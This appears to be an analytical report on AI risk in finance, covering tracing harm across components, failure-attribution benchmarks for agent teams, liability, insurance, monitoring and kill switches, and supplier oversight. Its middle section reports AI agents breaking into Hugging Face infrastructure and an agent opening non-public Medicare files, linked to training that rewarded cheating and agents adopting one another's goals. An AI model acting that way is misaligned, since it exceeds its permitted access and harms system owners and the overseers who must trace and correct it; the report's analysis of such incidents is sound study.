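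After the dot-com bubble, some customers of bankrupt internet companies kept their service and others lost it. WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, went bankrupt in July 2002 but kept its network running, and emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 under the name MCI. Excite@Home, which provided internet access through cable companies, cut off about 850,000 AT&T customers in December 2001, during its bankruptcy. AT&T needed several days to move them to its own network. Other cable companies paid to keep the service going for three more months.

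The comparison with fibre-optic networks is only partly reassuring. A cable in the ground can last for decades and costs little to keep, so new owners could wait for demand to catch up, but AI chips use a lot of electricity and age within years. A model might also fall behind its rivals if its owner stopped training it, and a new owner might not keep the staff who fix its security flaws. Users might therefore have to switch to another model, though they would probably have time to do so.

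Users should usually get more warning of a provider's financial trouble than of a technical outage, because financial trouble tends to show up in the provider's borrowing costs first. But a second provider is a weaker fallback than it would be in an outage. Two providers with separate software and data centres may still depend on the same investors, and if those investors lose faith in AI, both providers may raise their prices or close services in the same few months.

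## Why harm is hard to trace to one component

When a bankrupt provider closes a service, its customers know the cause of the disruption. The cause is harder to identify when a system keeps running but produces a bad result, because components from several firms may have contributed. Someone still has to decide what to repair and who should pay.

### Three faults and one loss

Suppose a data company sells banks a feed showing how much each business owes. One entry lists a builder's debt as £40,000 when it is actually £40 million. A language model that recommends loans relies on this figure, although the builder's accounts, which it also read, show £3 million of interest payments. The bank's rules require a loan officer to compare the debt figure with the accounts, but the officer skips this check. The bank lends, the builder defaults, and the bank loses £6 million.

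Lawyers usually begin with the "but for" test, under which a fault is a cause if the loss would not have happened without it. The bank would have lost nothing if the feed had been right, if the model had detected the mismatch, or if the officer had made the check. Each of the three faults is therefore a cause of the whole £6 million loss. Adding up what the bank would have saved by correcting each fault gives £18 million, three times the actual loss, so a court can't use the test to decide how to divide the loss.

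An equal split of £2 million each treats the faults as interchangeable, regardless of how careless each party was, how cheaply it could have prevented the loss and whether the bank was paying it to do so. The result also depends on how finely investigators divide the chain. If they discover that the data company copied the wrong figure from another supplier and should have caught it, there are four faults instead of three. The bank's share then drops to £1.5 million, even though the bank did nothing differently.

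The best component to fix may not belong to the party most to blame. Suppose one entry in 1,000 is wrong, the model overlooks half of the wrong entries, and officers skip one check in five. If these faults are independent, a wrong entry gets through once in 10,000 applications. Halving any of the three rates halves the number of bad loans, so the bank should start with whichever is cheapest to halve. That could be the rate of skipped checks, even if a court blames the data company.

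### When no single fault made the difference

In other cases, no fault passes the "but for" test. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to any applicant that either of two fraud-detection models flags. Both models wrongly flag a sound company, which closes for lack of credit. If only one model had made the error, the bank would still have refused the loan. The company would have survived if both models had been right.

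Lawyers know this problem from cases in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a fault counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring about the harm. The first model's error and the bank's rule were together enough for a refusal, but the rule alone was not, so the error was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second model.

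Correlated errors make such cases much more common. If two models each wrongly flag 2% of sound companies and their errors are independent, both will flag about one sound company in 2,500. If they always err on the same companies, both will flag one in 50. If twenty lenders refuse a company because of the same mistake, each can truthfully say that the company would have failed anyway.

### The problem of many hands

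In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a related difficulty, the "problem of many hands", a term the political theorist Dennis Thompson had used for government officials. When many people contribute to a computer system that causes harm, it may be impossible to find one whose conduct explains the harm, so perhaps nobody will have to answer for it.

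The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software contained errors, the manufacturer had left out hardware safety devices that an earlier machine had, and operators had become used to dismissing error messages. Investigators could still point to faulty lines of code. A language model's mistake usually can't be traced to a line of code, because the model's behaviour comes from training on a huge amount of text and on the ratings of many people, none of whom chose that particular answer.

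Nissenbaum thought people too easily treat the difficulty of finding one culprit as a reason to hold no one accountable. In the loan example, all three parties could have done better, and a court could require each of them to explain itself without deciding each one's exact share of the blame.

### Can a language model find the faulty agent?

Engineers have started to use language models to search the records of failed agent teams. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failure logs from 127 such teams. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. The labelling took them more than 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

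An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, which is a version of the "but for" test. If several errors qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best at naming the step, and it was right in 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the agent about 21% and the step about 12% of the time, averaged in the same way. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, the methods hardly ever found the right step.

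The methods did better across all the logs from one system, where each of the three correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. That could help a company decide which agent to improve first, but it wouldn't show a court which agent caused a particular customer's loss.

Accuracy has since improved a lot. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model map which steps used information from earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one log, an agent fetched a table of films, a second agent overlooked one film, and the team answered "five" instead of "six". The wrong number appeared only at the end, but the method traced the error to the second agent, as the human experts had.

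The table compares this method with giving a language model the whole log, using GLM-5.2 for both. The two tests use the original 184 failures and a newer set of 300, of which 89 counted towards the scores for naming the agent.

| Method | Right agent, original set | Right agent, newer set | Right step, original set | Right step, newer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 62.5% | 67.4% | 17.9% | 69.7% |
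| Map the steps and follow the error | 72.3% | 85.4% | 52.7% | 80.3% |

The 80.3% is less impressive given that even the simple method found the right step 69.7% of the time on the newer set. *ReCast* (2026) describes how researchers built the benchmark that supplied those 300 cases. They planted one error in each of many successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. The scoring is reliable because the cause of each failure is known, but someone investigating a real failure can't be sure there is one decisive error to find.

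Often, no single action makes an agent's failure inevitable. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failures by agents that served airline and shop customers, using replays to look for the first action after which the agent could no longer complete its task. They found such an action in only 66 cases, or 11%. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. The share of failures with such an action varied with the agent and the task, from 0% to 87.4% across their settings.

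When there is no such action, researchers may label the point where the agent gave up. Naagarajan and Streif found that on sets with many of these failures, always blaming the last step matched the labels 67–96% of the time. A program can therefore score well on these sets without reading the logs.

### Two benchmarks, two culprits

Researchers also disagree about what counts as the decisive error. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a missed check rather than the earlier mistake if a later agent had the job of catching that mistake, because the team could still have recovered until then.

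For the £6 million loan, the rule used by Zhang and colleagues picks out the data feed, while the rule used by Chen and colleagues picks out the loan officer, even though the facts are the same. Choosing between the rules is partly a judgement about whether people may rely on someone else to catch their mistakes, which better software can't settle.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a benchmark that accepts several expert views of the same failure. *ReplayRCA* (2026) takes a more practical approach and gives credit for naming a change that makes the task succeed when the agent retries from that point. The change need not correct the earliest cause of the failure, which is fine for an engineer but may not satisfy the person who has to pay for the harm.

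### Missing records, random answers and changed models

Even a good method for tracing failures is less accurate without complete records. Chen and colleagues gave a language model the complete records of 220 failures, including what each agent had read and how the team was set up. It named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%.

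These records came from experiments in which one group could see everything. In the loan example, the bank has the model's recommendation, the provider may have the request, and the data company has the feed. If the data company corrects the wrong entry without keeping a copy, it may be impossible to prove what the model received. The parties might also refuse to share their records, since those records could be used against them.

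Investigators could try rerunning the system. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs in a simulated set of everyday apps. With the recorded settings, 42 replays matched the originals on every check. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 did. Even without that reset, 66 replays had the same final database and test result as the originals, so most of the mismatches were minor.

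That was the easier part of the problem, because Liu and Lu replayed code the model had already written instead of asking it to write the code again. A language model usually picks its words partly at random. Even with this randomness switched off, small differences in how a server groups requests can change the answer. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers.

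A rare error may not recur when investigators try to reproduce it. If a model makes a particular mistake once in 200 attempts, an investigator who tries 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it. It would take about 600 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. Even then, reproducing the mistake would only prove that the model can make it, not that it did so on the day in question.

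The model may also have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates. A borrower may default two years after a bank approves the loan, and by then the provider may have retired the model or, as with Claude Fable 5, changed the filters around it. An investigator who tests the current version may wrongly clear the old one, or blame it for a fault introduced later.

### How long tracing took in two incidents

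Two incidents in 2026 show how much tracing harm can depend on the company whose agents caused it. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It could reconstruct what the agents had done inside its systems, but it didn't know which model they ran on.

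Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the records with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The investigators then used an open model on the company's own machines.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate its own agents, and that it connected them to the attack the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and made its involvement public on 21 July.

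OpenAI could have found the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. Another team had noticed related behaviour in late May. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't understand how significant that behaviour was. OpenAI had much of the necessary information, but it was spread among different people.

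Identifying the company didn't reveal a single cause either. OpenAI found that two of its models had taken part, although one did most of the damage. It attributed their behaviour to several factors, including training that had rewarded cheating, tasks that seemed impossible, and agents that took on one another's goals.

The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor".

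OpenAI had noted the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI needed the time between discovery and notification for "validating and investigating the facts". It emailed a public mailbox for security tips, where staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

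A company that deletes its agents' records after 30 days would already have deleted the relevant ones by the time OpenAI wrote. The government would also have had little reason to investigate, since the website kept working and nobody had complained. In both incidents the agents were in OpenAI's internal tests, not working for a bank or hospital, so the delays may not be typical of deployed systems. The delays also come only from cases that somebody eventually traced, and we can't count the cases that nobody did.

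### Who pays?

A customer doesn't always need to know which component failed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man had bought plane tickets after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. A British Columbia tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

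The tribunal reached this decision without learning why the chatbot was wrong or even what kind of program it was. The airline was responsible for checking the information it gave customers and hadn't taken reasonable care. This helps customers, but the case was a small claim and doesn't bind other courts.

When a deploying firm compensates a customer, how much it can recover from its model provider often depends more on their contract than on what caused the harm. Providers' standard terms commonly limit what they owe to the fees the firm paid over the previous twelve months. If the bank in the example paid its provider £200,000 a year, it could recover at most that amount, about 3% of its £6 million loss, even with perfect proof that the model was at fault. A £300,000 investigation into the cause therefore wouldn't be worth paying for. In the 1990s, Nissenbaum criticised software companies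 for claiming ownership of their programs while disclaiming responsibility for the harm those programs did.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which it adopted in 2024, will make some claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive tells courts to presume some of this in certain situations:

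- If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

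The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

Suppose a hospital's software leaves a warning out of a discharge letter and a patient takes two medicines that harm her in combination. She might be able to claim compensation without explaining what went wrong inside the model. If several companies are liable, she can demand the full amount from any of them, without waiting for them to argue about causes and settle the shares among themselves.

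The directive would not apply to most of the losses in a financial crisis. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. It wouldn't help the bank that lost £6 million, a company that closed because lenders wrongly refused it credit, or an investor whose agent sold at the bottom of the market. They would have to rely on contracts and national law.

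Another proposed European law might have helped some of them. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness led to an AI system's harmful output. It would have applied to claims under national law, which can include claims for financial loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

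### Why insurers worry about one fault with many claims

Insurance could pay victims while the companies argue over who is responsible, but some insurers are trying to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time.

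Harm is hard to trace partly because it is hard to tell why a model made a mistake, and partly because losses can be correlated. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could handle a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim, and charges each firm £12,000. It collects £120 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will nearly always receive between 70 and 130 a year and can cover a bad year from its reserves. If all the firms depend on one model, and claims arise only when a fault in that model hits every firm at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes £10 billion in the other. That is more than 80 years of premiums, although the average yearly cost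 is £100 million in both cases.

The cause can also affect how much an insurer owes. Suppose a bank's policy pays the cost of each event above £100,000, and 1,000 customers each claim £50,000 from the bank because its chatbot gave them wrong answers. The insurer pays nothing if each answer counts as a separate event, but £49.9 million if all the answers result from one faulty update and the policy treats that as one event. The bank and its insurer would therefore have strong reasons to prefer different accounts of what happened.

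AI can still be insured despite these problems. Munich Re has sold cover for errors by AI systems since 2018, and an insurer can limit how much it will pay for the failure of any one provider. But such a limit leaves the largest shared losses with the firms that use the model.

### Would strict liability make tracing unnecessary?

A simpler rule, strict liability, would make the deploying firm pay for any harm its AI system causes, even if the firm was careful. The customer would need to prove only that the system caused the harm. The firm chose the model, decided what it could do and earned money from it, so it is better placed than the customer to prevent mistakes or insure against them. Nissenbaum also favoured strict liability, but for software producers.

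For an ordinary mistake by a chatbot or a lending model, this reply seems largely right. The customer in the Air Canada case would have won more easily under such a rule, and nobody would have had to examine the chatbot. The rule works less well when the victim doesn't know whose system was involved. Hugging Face couldn't have named a defendant on 16 July, and the Australian government didn't know for twelve weeks that it had anything to claim for.

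Liability law has trouble with harm that no single firm caused. If a thousand trading agents amplify a fall in share prices, an investor can't show that any one fund's sales made a noticeable difference. Courts have sometimes allowed claims despite a similar problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue makers of a drug that her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she couldn't tell which company had made it. Each company's liability depended on its share of the market. But those companies had all sold a harmful drug, while a fund that sells shares in a falling market usually hasn't done anything wrong.

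A firm that owes compensation may be unable to pay it. If a model's error costs 5,000 customers £20,000 each, their bank owes £100 million, more than the entire capital of some small banks. If twenty banks made the same error, they would all owe compensation at once, so a rule meant to protect customers could help turn a shared error into a banking problem.

Paying compensation doesn't repair the fault either. In the loan example, strict liability might lead the bank to check its loans more carefully, but the wrong entry would stay in the feed and could mislead every other bank that bought the feed. To correct the entry, somebody would still have to trace the loss to the feed.

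The party that could repair a fault most cheaply may have little reason to do so. Suppose a flaw in a provider's model costs each of 100 banks £50,000 a year, and the provider could remove it for £1 million. The repair is worthwhile because the banks together lose £5 million a year, but no single bank would pay £1 million to save £50,000 a year. If the banks' contracts prevent them from recovering much of their losses from the provider, it may leave the flaw in place. The banks could share the cost of the repair or make the provider pay for its part in the losses, but they would first need to know that their losses came from the same flaw.

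Strict liability might lead firms to do more tracing, because a bank that has to pay for every mistake has a good reason to demand complete records from its suppliers before it signs a contract. A large bank can probably insist on this, while a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

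## Which safeguards work on the system and not only the model

Liability can push a bank to correct its own mistakes, but it gives the bank little reason to care whether other banks are making the same ones. A safeguard for the whole system has to change something that no single bank controls, such as how many banks rely on one model or how much their agents combined could sell in an hour.

### Why monitoring can come too late

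The most general argument about safeguards comes from Nagaraj and Lee, who say that monitoring and after-the-fact detection can't remove the part of the risk that agents share, and that only prevention can. Both work at the Federal Reserve, but their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

Suppose many firms each run a payment agent on the same model. In any year there is a 0.5% chance of a fault that makes every agent send £1 million to the wrong account. Small, unrelated errors cost each firm another £10,000 a year on average. The expected loss is £15,000 per firm, but Nagaraj and Lee are interested in bad years. They use a measure called expected shortfall, which here is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. As long as the shared fault has a yearly chance p of no more than 1%, this is:

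Loss per firm in the worst 1% of years = M × p / 0.01 + m

With a £1 million loss from the shared fault (M) and £10,000 of ordinary errors (m), the formula gives £510,000. Adding more firms doesn't reduce this figure, because the formula doesn't include the number of firms. If the same faults struck each firm independently, the figure would approach £15,000 as more firms joined.

The argument then turns to harm that nobody can undo. If the money is gone by the time an alarm sounds, the alarm doesn't reduce the loss. In a simplified version of Nagaraj and Lee's formula, the shared part of the loss is:

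M × g × (1 − c) × p / 0.01

Here g is the share of firms exposed to the shared fault, and c is the share of the harmful payments that prevention makes impossible.

| Change | Shared loss per firm in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|
| None | £500,000 |
| Ten times as many firms | £500,000 |
| An alarm that sounds after the payments have left | £500,000 |
| Half the firms stop using agents for payments | £250,000 |
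| Prevention makes half the harmful payments impossible | £250,000 |
| Both of the last two | £125,000 |

This conclusion depends on the assumption that review cannot block an irreversible act. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if a check has some chance of blocking such an act, it can partly replace prevention. In the example, a check that stopped 90% of the wrong payments in time would cut the shared loss from £500,000 to £50,000. They say the assumption is a claim about how a particular system is built, and that its designers have to defend it case by case.

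Some of the harm an agent could cause in finance can be stopped or undone. A bank can hold a large payment for an hour before releasing it, and exchanges can cancel some trades, as they did in 2010. But a bank can't take back leaked customer records. A check on the agent also has to recognise the fault, which it may not do if both run on the same model.

Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative too. In one example, an agent has a 0.6% chance of causing an irreversible loss of at least $50,000, and its owner will tolerate an average loss of $2,500 in the worst 1% of cases. The formula puts that average at $29,700 or more, so under their assumptions no amount of review would make the agent acceptable. A designer could do this calculation before building anything, but would need a realistic figure in place of the 0.6%, and Nagaraj and Lee call estimating such figures the central unsolved problem.

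### How much variety is enough

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single foundation model. The obvious way to do this is to spread firms across several models, which acts on common shocks and correlated errors. But a second model also has faults. Suppose the firms in the payment example divide themselves equally among several models, each with its own independent 0.5% chance of a serious fault:

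| Number of models | Shared loss per firm in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|
| 1 | £500,000 |
| 2 | £500,000 |
| 4 | £254,000 |
| 20 | £73,000 |

Going from one model to two makes no difference on this measure, because faults half as large happen twice as often. A second model does make it very unlikely that every firm fails at once, which matters if customers need another firm to turn to. Larger gains require many models with independent faults, and the studies of correlated errors suggest that faults in models from different providers are far from independent.

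Using a variety of models can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the best lending model has an error variance of 1 and the second-best has 1.5. If half the lenders use each, the market's average estimate is more accurate than if they all used the best one, but only if the correlation between the two models' errors is below about 0.61. Above that, the weaker model adds more error than it cancels.

Even when a market with a mix of models does better overall, the lenders with the weaker model do worse than their rivals, so no lender will volunteer to use it. A regulator could cap the share of lending that depends on one model, or require banks that use the most popular model to hold more capital. Either rule could push small banks towards models they don't understand. Requiring every bank to pass the same test could also reduce variety by accident, if one model is known to pass it.

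### Limits on what agents may do

A bank can prevent some harm by not giving an agent the power to cause it. An agent that can only draft payments can't send £1 million to the wrong account by itself, whatever model it runs on. Nagaraj and Lee suggest sending irreversible actions through a separate system that contains no agents and has its own authorisation.

Having a person approve everything is impractical. Breeden said in June that firms probably couldn't have a person check everything their agents do (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026). If an agent proposes 1,000 payments a day and a careful check takes two minutes, checking them all takes more than 33 hours of work a day. A bank would probably check only the large or unusual payments, so a fault that produced many small ones could get through.

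The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published guidance for firms in November, titled *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and can control the risks "in real time and in stress situations". Senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the agent. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that firms should consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all, and how to establish what the customer allowed it to do.

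These safeguards are mostly duties of individual firms, and limits that look cautious at each firm can add up to a large risk. If 1,000 funds each let an agent sell £10 million of shares a day without approval, the agents can sell £10 billion a day between them. Identical limits can also make agents stop trading at the same time, as many firms' systems did in the 2010 flash crash. A supervisor would therefore have to look at the total across firms, and might prefer that their limits differ.

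Firms can also limit contagion by restricting which other agents each agent can reach. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if each compromised agent passes a fault to 1.5 others on average, a large outbreak reaches about 58% of agents. Dividing the agents into ten isolated groups keeps an outbreak that starts in one group below 6% of all agents. But an attacker who can start outbreaks in all ten groups can still reach about 58%, so isolation protects better against accidents than against a well-prepared attack.

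### Halting the market or switching off the agents

Circuit breakers can reduce amplification by giving buyers time to arrive, as the five-second trading pause in 2010 may have done. In a speech in Sintra, Portugal, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). In September, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

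Some evidence suggests that trading halts help. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, 7% falls in the S&P 500 triggered 15-minute halts in American share trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market. But its members run or trade on those markets, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts.

Traders may also rush to sell before a halt because they fear being unable to sell once it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and more likely to reach the limit that triggers a halt. That likelihood rises steeply as the price approaches the limit.

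China's experience in January 2016 fits this theory. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if a major share index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. On the first trading day of the year the index fell 5%, and after the pause it reached 7% within minutes. Three days later it passed both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so this doesn't prove the rule caused the rush to sell. But the two limits were unusually close together, which left traders little time to trade after the first halt.

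Trading agents could make the magnet effect stronger, because thousands of them could calculate in the same second that a halt is near, whereas human traders notice at different times. But an agent whose owner has told it to ignore the limit wouldn't rush to trade before the halt. None of the market simulations described earlier tested agents with a circuit breaker.

A kill switch could stop the agents and leave the market open, but if agents supply half the buy orders, switching them off could deepen the fall it was meant to stop. The switch could also leave trades half finished. A fund's agent might have bought £100 million of shares and be cut off before it buys protection against a fall in their price.

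Who controls the switch also matters. A bank can turn off its own agents, but it can't see the whole market. A provider could turn off a model for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but that would also cut off hospitals and shops that had nothing to do with the market fall. A regulator's switch could be more selective if the regulator could identify which orders came from agents, but it would attract attackers, because whoever controlled it could stop a large part of the market.

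### Fallbacks for many firms at once

Fallbacks can help when a shock hits many firms at once, but each firm usually tests its own fallback alone. Suppose ten banks name the same backup provider, and each would need 10% of the provider's computing capacity. If the provider keeps 30% free, every bank passes its own test, but only three of the ten could switch on the same day. A joint exercise in which all ten actually switch would reveal the shortage. It would also put real services at risk, so supervisors might begin with less important ones.

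The Bank of England has also raised the idea of one bank taking over another's basic functions. If a bank's systems failed for a week, its customers might use a second bank to see their balances, receive wages and pay rent. The second bank would need a recent copy of the accounts in a format it could read, a way to identify the customers, and a rule about who bears the loss if it pays out too much.

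Under Sheltered Harbor, an American industry programme that began in 2015, banks store protected copies of customers' account data in a standard format, separately from their own systems. Another institution can then use the copies to restore access to the accounts. The programme doesn't give that institution enough staff or computing power to serve several million extra customers.

Such a scheme would work best if one bank failed alone, for example after a cyberattack. If the fault were in a model that both banks used, the second bank would be affected too. Pairing banks that depend on different suppliers would help, but somebody would have to know which suppliers each bank uses.

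### What stress tests can find

The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank and the FCA carry out AI-specific stress tests. In her reply, Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable. She wrote that the Bank was using AI scenarios to guide its wider stress testing and was working to include them in cyber and operational tests. The Bank could also use its simulations with other central banks to explore how to write agents' objectives so that they take account of public policy.

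In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor might tell each of twenty banks to assume that its lending model has underpriced a group of loans. If each replies that it could cope by selling £2 billion of bonds, all twenty pass. But together they would have to sell £40 billion, which might lower the price so much that some could no longer cope. To find this out, the supervisor has to add up the planned sales, work out the new bond price and ask the banks again.

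The Bank of England has experience with exercises of this type. Randall Kroszner of its Financial Policy Committee told the Treasury Committee in July that the Bank's system-wide exercises give firms data they didn't have before, which helps them see which trades are crowded (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The Bank's exercises on a cloud outage could similarly help firms see which fallbacks they share.

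Stress tests cover only the scenarios somebody thought of. Nagaraj and Lee recommend reverse stress tests, which start with a failure and work backwards to what could cause it. A supervisor might ask what would have to happen for a third of small companies to lose access to credit within a month. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative calculation, the limit under the most pressure varied by scenario, so a firm that prepared for only one bad scenario would have set some safeguards too low.

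Firms may also use language models to work out their answers. If they do, a shared error could make every bank underestimate the same loss.

### Direct oversight of suppliers

A bank can ask its cloud company how it prepares for outages, but may have to accept whatever answer it gets. Britain and the EU now let financial regulators question some suppliers directly. In Britain these suppliers are called critical third parties. The Treasury chooses them, usually on the regulators' recommendation, and can add or remove companies later, as the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* explains.

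The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* lists them as the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. They must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Regulators can require them to test how they would handle severe disruptions, report incidents in stages and assess themselves, and can order reviews by outside experts. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* stresses that banks keep all their duties when they use such a supplier.

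The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) created a similar regime. European supervisors designated 19 companies under it in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Tata Consultancy Services. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026) reported that British and European regulators have since agreed to cooperate on oversight.

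Neither the EU's 2025 list nor Britain's first four designations include a specialist model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Some of the listed companies develop or sell language models, but regulators chose them mainly for their cloud and other technology services. If OpenAI's models failed while the cloud kept running, these regimes would give regulators no direct authority over OpenAI. Breeden's letter says Britain could designate an AI provider if its failure threatened financial stability.

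Direct oversight can make an outage less likely and get information to regulators and affected firms faster. But it doesn't create a second supplier, and banks might treat a designated supplier as officially safe and depend on it even more. Under DORA, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to temporarily stop using a critical supplier's service. If many firms had no working alternative, that order would cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

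Members of the Treasury Committee also doubted whether regulators could properly examine such complicated companies. At the July hearing, Bobby Dean asked whether the Bank of England had enough staff and expertise. Nathanaël Benjamin, a director at the Bank, replied that its banking supervisors had divisions of specialists in operational resilience, and that the four companies were open to discussion. The regime had only just begun, so there were no results to settle the question.

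### What international rules ask of banks and AI developers

The Financial Stability Board called on financial institutions in June 2026 to create safeguards against AI-related risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). Business Quarter reports that the Board's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption cover areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The Board can't make binding law, so the practices depend on national regulators. Those four areas mostly concern how one institution manages its own systems, so twenty banks could follow good practice in all of them and still choose the same model.

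The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drew up in 2025, applies to companies that develop models. They can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires developers to assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

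The Code asks developers to look beyond a single model to some extent. When they search for other serious risks, they have to consider threats to critical sectors and economic security, whether harm could cascade, how many people and businesses use the model, and whether it might collude or conflict with other AI systems. If a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer should normally send a first report within two days of learning of its involvement.

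A developer could use this process to assess what would happen if its own model failed at every customer at once. Assessing whether a rival's model would fail on the same cases would be much harder, because the developer can't see how the rival's customers use that model. The Code therefore covers part of the risk from a common shock, but others would have to address most of the risk from correlated errors across providers.

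### Did the Bank of England wait too long?

In early 2026 the Treasury Committee accused British authorities of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The committee said it was unclear why the Treasury had been so slow to use powers it had held for more than a year.

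Breeden rejected the accusation in her April letter. She pointed to the Bank's rules on model risk, its surveys and meetings with firms, its work with the AI Security Institute, and the Financial Policy Committee's request for more work on agents in payments and markets. She wrote that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified".

Breeden and the committee seem to have meant different things by waiting. Most of what Breeden listed was monitoring, research and guidance, whereas the committee wanted specific new requirements for firms and suppliers. By that standard, the committee's criticism had some merit in April, when the Treasury had not designated any companies. The July designations met part of the committee's demand, because they covered large cloud companies but no specialist AI developer.

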